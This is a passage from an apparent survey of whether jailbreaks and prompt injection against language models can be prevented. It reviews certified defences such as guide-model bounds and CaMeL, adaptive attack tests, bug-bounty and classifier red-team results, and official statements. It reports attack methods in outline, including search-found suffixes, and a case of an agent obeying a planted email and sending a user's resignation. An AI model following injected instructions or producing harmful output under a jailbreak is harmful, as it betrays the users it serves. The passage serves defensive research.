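2. A program compares $L(y \mid x)$, the probability that $L$ gave this response, with $G(y)$, the probability that the guide gives the same text.
3. If $L(y \mid x)$ is at most $2^{kN_y}$ times $G(y)$, where $N_y$ is the number of tokens in the response and $k$ is a setting, the user receives $y$.
4. Otherwise $L$ tries again. After $T$ failed tries, the system declines to answer.

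For every prompt $x$ and every response $y$, the probability that the system gives $y$ is then at most

$$2^{kN_y}\cdot T \cdot G(y).$$

On any one try, $L$ proposes $y$ with probability $L(y \mid x)$, and the program accepts it only if that probability is at most $2^{kN_y} G(y)$. The chance that $L$ proposes $y$ and the program accepts it is therefore at most $2^{kN_y} G(y)$ on each try, and at most $T$ times that over $T$ tries. The bound does not depend on the prompt, so it holds for any prompt an attacker chooses.

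Emde and colleagues illustrate the comparison with a numerical example. $L$ gives each token of a response a probability of 0.1. The guide gives each token 0.05 if the response is on the intended subject and 0.01 otherwise. $L$'s probability per token is therefore 2 times the guide's for a suitable response and 10 times for an unsuitable one. With $k = 2$, the program allows a ratio of up to $2^2 = 4$ per token, so it accepts the suitable response and rejects the unsuitable one.

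With one try, the bound for an unsuitable response of ten tokens is

$$4^{10} \times 0.01^{10} = 0.04^{10} \approx 10^{-14}.$$

An attacker might find a prompt that makes $L$ almost certain to write this response. The ratio of $L$'s probability to the guide's would then be even larger, and the program would reject the response. To get it accepted, the attacker would need a prompt that makes $L$ write it with a probability of at most $10^{-14}$.

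In their medical test, Emde and colleagues used Llama-3-8B as the main model and trained a 184-million-parameter guide on questions and answers from medical research. They chose $k$ so that the bound was at most $10^{-5}$ for every off-topic answer in a test set. The system then rejected 15% of suitable answers, and its score on the medical benchmark PubMedQA fell from 73.4% to 66.7%. With a bound of $10^{-10}$, the score fell to 47.7%.

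These bounds apply to each response separately. Emde and colleagues recommend a bound of about $10^{-9}$ for a service that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one unwanted response a year. At that bound, any one text would appear at most about once in three years, but there are a vast number of unwanted texts. If a ten-token response had 32 plausible choices for each token, there would be about $10^{15}$ possible responses. In the numerical case, their separate bounds would add up to about 12. Since no probability can exceed 1, that sum doesn't limit the chance of producing one of them.

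The total is useful only if the guide is very selective. For ten-token responses with $k = 2$, the guide must give the unwanted responses a combined probability well below one in a million. For 100 tokens, the limit is about $6 \times 10^{-61}$. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot calculate the total in practice, because the set of unwanted responses is too large and too hard to define.

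The method suits narrow tasks because a guide trained only on medical text should give instructions for tax fraud a low probability. In a general chatbot, harmful and harmless answers often cover the same subjects in the same vocabulary. A guide that gave high probability to good chemistry answers and very low probability to dangerous ones would need much of the judgement that the main model lacks. Emde and colleagues say that their small guides may not distinguish sentences with similar wording and opposite meanings.

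Because the guide ignores the prompt, it also can't take into account which question a reply answers. A tax chatbot's guide would accept "Once a year" as readily for a question about how often to shower as for one about how often to file a tax return. An attacker could also ask the main model to begin its reply with text to which the guide assigns high probability. The bound would still hold, but it would be weaker for that reply.

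### Limits on actions

Some agent designs guarantee limits on actions without having to classify text. Researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere proposed CaMeL in 2025 to defend against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page, email or document that an agent will read. CaMeL separates choosing actions from reading untrusted text.

Suppose a user asks an agent to send meeting notes to Anna, but someone has planted a sentence in the notes telling the agent to send them to a stranger.

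1. One language model sees only the user's request and writes a short program: find the notes, look up Anna's address and send the email.
2. If the program needs information from the notes, a second language model extracts it. This model cannot use any tools, so it can only return data.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and records where each piece of data came from.
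4. Before each action, the interpreter checks a policy, for example that private notes may go only to people whom the user has named.

The planted sentence cannot add a step, because the model that writes the program never receives it. If the sentence corrupts a value, such as the address, the interpreter still has a record that the value came from an untrusted source and can stop the email. The guarantee holds for every text that the agent might read, even one that controls the second model's output. The permitted probability of a forbidden action can be zero, because software makes the final decision rather than random sampling. This is a practical use of the exact monitors described earlier, which stop every forbidden action and no permitted one.

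The guarantee requires a correct interpreter, complete records of where data came from, and a policy that forbids the right actions. It doesn't ensure that the data is true, so the planted sentence can still make a summary of the notes false. The design also works less well when the user wants the agent to follow instructions in a document, because the steps have to depend on text the planning model should not see.

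Jailbreaks are outside its scope for a different reason. The design treats the user as trusted, but in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. He can prompt the planning model directly, and if he wants harmful text, he needs no forbidden action to get it.

### Certificates from sampled prompts

Statistical certificates require much less of the system. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for describing a distribution of prompts. A tester can, for example, represent related questions as points in a network and generate conversations by following random paths between them. The program draws prompts independently, another procedure judges the responses, and the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard statistical method, gives a range for the true failure rate.

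The method needs no access to the model's internals and works for any behaviour that someone can judge reliably. But it bounds only an average over the chosen distribution, so an attacker can keep using a wording that fails. Erase-and-check, smoothing and VALID give bounds for each prompt in their sets, and these hold even if an attacker chooses the worst one.

Chaudhary and colleagues argue that some failures are inevitable in such a large input space. They also argue that statistical certification of this kind is the strongest guarantee possible for deployed systems, which goes too far because VALID's bound and CaMeL's limits on actions hold for every prompt. This second claim is more plausible for a general chatbot whose developer wants a guarantee about every kind of harmful text.

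Sampling can give strong evidence that a system is unsafe. Chaudhary and colleagues found with 95% confidence that prompts from an adversarial distribution made Qwen-3 4B, a small open model, reveal private email information at least 24% of the time. An attacker who drew prompts from the same distribution would need only a few tries on average.

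## What tests of defended models show

### Keeping one word out

A jailbreak can succeed because the developer defined harm badly or because the system fails to enforce a good definition. Kim and colleagues removed the first possibility by calling an output unsafe if and only if it contains the word "purple". They then trained three small open models to avoid the word, using questions likely to elicit it, such as what colour red and blue make when mixed.

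On new questions of this kind, models trained with the best method never used the word "purple". When the researchers added suffixes found by automated search, the trained models avoided the word in at most 3.5% of cases. After further training on such suffixes, the models avoided it with all the new suffixes that the researchers had prepared against the earlier models. But when the researchers ran a fresh search against the retrained models, the models avoided the word in only 0% to 8.7% of cases.

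Each round did increase the computation the attack needed. For one model, the suffix grew from 20 tokens to 100 and then to 300, and the search grew from 100 steps to about 500 and then to 2,300. The attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time.

Undecidability cannot explain these failures, because a program can easily search a text for a word. A filter that searched the outputs this way enforced the rule where training had failed, as the theorem about decidable policies implies. Concentration of measure doesn't explain them either, since adding 300 tokens to a one-line question is not a small change. More likely, training on examples did not teach the models a rule that holds for prompts unlike those examples. Kim and colleagues found that output filters also nearly solve common jailbreak benchmarks when the filters use the benchmark's own definition of harm. For real harms, the difficulty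 is then in defining what counts as harmful.

### Attackers with full access

Chen and colleagues ran white-box tests, in which the attacker knows everything about the model and its defence. They used 50 harmful requests from AdvBench and three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table gives the share of requests that each system still refused.

| Defence | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
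|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Four deterministic defences | 0% | 0–2% | 0% |
| Random token replacement | 82% | 86% | 82% |
| Random masking | 86% | 88% | 80% |
| SmoothLLM | 62% | 68% | 64% |

The deterministic defences include a filter for unnatural text and an added safety reminder. A program identified refusals by their wording, so any other reply counted as a failure of the defence, even if the reply was useless.

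The results depend heavily on how well the attack is adapted to the defence. Against Llama-3 with the text filter, an attack that ignored the filter succeeded 8% of the time. An attack that targeted the whole system with the same amount of search succeeded 88% of the time, and 99.3% with five times as many steps. Testing only the first attack would have greatly overstated the defence's robustness.

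Chen and colleagues suspect that the high figures for randomised defences have a similar cause, because randomness makes it hard to tell during a search whether a change helped. Their certificates cover an average of about two substitutions, or about six in the test designed for suffix attacks, far fewer than the 20 tokens the attacker could add. They argue that 20 tokens are enough to make a detector classify a harmful request as safe, for example by adding an instruction to refuse and explain the danger. But that instruction makes the request harmless, so the detector is right to let it through. The true robustness of these defences could be anywhere between the small certified guarantee and the 62% to 88% measured.

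The near-zero results for deterministic defences are worse than concentration of measure would imply. Concentration guarantees a nearby error, but the prompt that causes it may make a different request. In these tests the harmful request stayed in place and text was added around it, so something about how the models treat added text must explain the failures.

### The same attack under another system prompt

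Uneven training is one possible reason attacks still succeed. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, prepared three published attacks against seven open models in their default settings. They then changed only the system prompt, using ordinary personality descriptions unrelated to safety. In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality made the attack more successful.

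A conscientious personality raised the success rate of one attack on Llama-2-7B from 2% to 58%. For another attack, on Llama-3.1-8B, personalities lowered the rate from 54% to as little as 2%. Without an attack, no personality led a model to answer a harmful request. No personality was safe or unsafe in itself, because its effect depended on the attack. The conscientious one raised the success rate of a second attack on Llama-2-7B by only 4 percentage points and did not change that of a third.

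Park and colleagues suggest that safety training may not carry over equally to all settings. This resembles the explanation for failures under unusual tokenisations. They also found that a prompt's position along a refusal direction inside the model strongly predicted whether the attack would work. None of the inevitability theorems predicts that a sentence about personality would matter so much. If uneven training is the cause, broader training should reduce the weakness, although nobody has shown that broader training would remove it.

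Tests of commercial systems also show differences that a general theorem can't explain. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compared two leading systems released six months apart. Experts needed 10 minutes to defeat one system's safeguards against biological misuse and more than 7 hours to defeat the other's. Differences in general ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in robustness between models. The institute concluded that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its defences.

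However, its testers found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests, in every system they tested. This would be expected if jailbreaks were inevitable, but also if every company's defences were still immature. Either way, the fortyfold difference in effort is evidence that defences can improve a great deal.

### Guards in use

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are safeguards trained on artificial examples that a language model writes from a list of permitted and forbidden subjects. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attempts, nobody got the model to answer all ten target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. One reported jailbreak seemed to succeed, but only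 because a software error let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had triggered.

That version refused too many harmless requests for general use. A later one blocked over 95% of a set of jailbreak attempts, while the model alone blocked 14%. It raised the refusal rate in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four designs. It counted a serious failure when a single attack got a model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gave.

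| Guard | Serious failures | Attempts | Failures per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two such classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Activation probe, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

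The first design failed partly because attackers got answers in a disguised form that looked harmless without the prompt. This is the only measured failure that closely matches an impossibility theorem, Glukhov and colleagues' result about guards that check only the output. The remedy, a guard that also reads the prompt, is consistent with the theorem, which does not cover such guards.

The improvement in the last row could partly reflect chance or changes in the test. If attempts were independent and the first design's failure rate still applied, 198,000 attempts would produce at most one serious failure about 12% of the time. The target questions and rewards also changed between rounds. No one found a universal jailbreak for the third design during the reward programme, but experts outside the programme found some with automated tools and substantial effort. Government testers also found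 a universal jailbreak that led Anthropic to rework its safeguards instead of patching the one weakness.

The safeguards of 2026 are stronger but still incomplete. Hall (2026) reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 130 jailbreaks already known to a bug-bounty firm worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The Fable 5 figure is a minimum because the firm lost access before it finished testing. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* used four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests. Judges confirmed 702 harmful replies from Fable 5 and 1,620 from Opus 4.8. Newer models are not better in every respect. Anthropic found that the model behind Fable 5.1 handled single harmful requests somewhat worse than other recent Claude models, although it refused malicious coding tasks about as often.

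Testers disagree about which of these failures matter. In June 2026 the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 after researchers at Amazon got it to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, so the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic has since proposed rating a jailbreak's severity by how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, and how easy it is to use and to discover. Under this scale, a jailbreak that adds nothing to those tools gets the lowest rating, even if it works reliably.

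Anthropic also states that making any model fully robust is "probably impossible". In its statement on access to Fable 5, it says only that perfect resistance is probably not possible at present. Alongside the stronger claim, it draws an analogy to software, saying that no software is immune to vulnerabilities. The analogy gives a reason to expect more failures, but it does not establish that failures are permanent, because engineers have proved some programs correct.

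### How much ability a jailbroken model keeps

Defenders once had some reason to hope that jailbreaking a model would make its answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two complicated attacks on Claude Opus 4, its score on a set of hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one and 49% under the other.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, repeated this kind of test with 28 jailbreaks and five sets of science questions. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model they tested, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score. Opus 4.6, at its longest reasoning setting, lost 7.7%. One reason is that stronger models can decode disguised questions and still have enough ability left to answer them.

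The strongest attack was an automated method called Boundary Point Jailbreaking. It got between 92% and 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts past Anthropic's latest deployed classifier, depending on the model, and reduced the model's ability by less than 5%. Making the attack better at evading the classifier did not make the answers worse. Four months earlier, Cunningham and colleagues had reported that 1,736 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak of their newest design. The two tests measured different things, since a prompt can pass a classifier without getting a detailed answer. Still, a better search method can quickly overturn a good test record.

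The ability tests used harmless multiple-choice questions, so they are an imperfect stand-in for requests for help with a weapon. Performance fell more on questions that needed more reasoning, and it fell by an average of 40% in a preliminary test on a longer agent task. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless recommend that safety cases, the structured arguments companies make that a system is safe enough to release, not rely on jailbreaks making a model less capable.

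### How success grows with repeated attempts

In practice, the share of harmful requests still unanswered falls more slowly than exponentially with the number of tries, because the easy requests succeed early and the hard ones remain. The decline would be exponential if every request had the same chance of success on each try. Earlier researchers described the actual decline with a power law, under which every tenfold increase in tries divides the unanswered share by the same factor.

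Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the fixed factor. In Biroli's model, each request has a barrier $E$ and succeeds with probability $e^{-E}$ on an average try. The barriers follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The share of requests still unanswered after $N$ tries is then approximately

$$U(N) = \mathbb{E}_{E}\big[\exp(-N e^{-E})\big].$$

For the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the fitted values are $\mu = 4.40$ and $\sigma = 1.76$. The formula gives an unanswered share of about 37% after 100 tries, 7% after 1,000 and 0.4% after 10,000. The first tenfold increase in tries divides the share by about 5, and the second by about 17. A power law through the first two figures would give about 1.4% after 10,000 tries, more than three times as much.

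Curves fitted to at most 100 variations of each prompt correctly predicted the results for 10,000. Biroli also offers an explanation for earlier reports that the power law eventually gives way to a faster, exponential decline. A test set contains a limited number of requests, so after enough tries only the hardest few still affect the result, and the chance that any single request remains unanswered falls exponentially.

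The experiments covered five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and no separate guard. Most of the experiments added random noise directly to the embeddings, which users of a commercial chatbot cannot do, though a check with altered characters gave a similar pattern. The mathematical model applies only to independent attempts, so it does not cover attackers who learn from each refusal.

The main limitation for the question of inevitability is that using a bell curve assumes every request has a finite barrier and will therefore succeed eventually. If a guard blocked some requests in every wording, the share of requests still blocked would never fall to zero, however many tries were made. A good fit up to 10,000 tries cannot rule this out for a different system or for untested requests.

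### What each reply gives away

An attacker who learns from replies can do better than one who guesses. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, treat an attack as an attempt to learn a hidden fact. If one reply reveals at most $I$ bits about the fact and the attacker accepts an error probability of $\varepsilon$, they claim that the number of queries must satisfy

$$N \ge \frac{\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}{I}.$$

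With $\varepsilon$ at 1% and 0.01 bits per reply, this gives about 664 queries.

In tests on seven models, attackers who saw only the answers needed about a thousand queries. Those who also saw token probabilities needed about a hundred, and those who saw the model's full reasoning needed a few dozen. For attacks that adapted to the replies, the number of queries was almost exactly inversely proportional to the estimated leak. Attacks that only paraphrased a fixed set of instructions needed far more queries and did not follow this pattern.

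The bound is wrong as stated for a yes-or-no fact. If a single reply fully reveals the fact, $I$ is 1 bit and one query is enough, but the formula gives a minimum of 6.6 queries. For two equally likely possibilities and a 1% error, the inequality used in the proof implies only $N \ge 0.92/I$, or 92 queries in the example. The original formula holds when the hidden fact has enough possible values, as with the text of a secret system prompt.

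Jailbreaking also differs from learning a fixed fact, because the attacker needs a prompt that works and there may not be one. The results are therefore most useful for estimating how many queries an attack needs. Hiding the model's reasoning and probabilities can multiply that number by tens, and a limit on queries may then stop the attack. Neither hiding this information nor limiting queries helps against an attacker who already has a working prompt.

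### Official statements on prompt injection

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C says that developers may never be able to fully prevent prompt injection. In SQL injection, an older kind of attack, someone types database commands into a form meant for data. Programmers can prevent it by sending commands and data to the database separately. A language model receives instructions and data in a single string and only predicts the next token, so nothing in its design keeps them separate.

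This argument is about how current models work and uses none of the inevitability theorems. It explains why training a model to ignore planted instructions provides no guarantee, but it doesn't prove that every such model must fail. David C advises developers to use ordinary software to limit what the system can do. For example, a model reading a stranger's email should have no more privileges than the stranger.

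OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) similarly describes the problem as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to online scams. OpenAI trained a language model to search for attacks on its browser agent. In one case, a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked only for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI said it used such discoveries to train a more resistant agent and make attacks harder. Anthropic also reports improved resistance, with Mythos 5 achieving the best result to that date on an outside benchmark for prompt injection.

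OpenAI calls deterministic guarantees "challenging", which is weaker than calling them impossible. Designs such as CaMeL already provide them for actions, if someone can list in advance which actions to allow. Writing that list is much harder for a browser agent, which has to send emails, make purchases and fill in forms on websites its developers have never seen. A policy strict enough to rule out every harmful action would also block much of what people want the agent to do.
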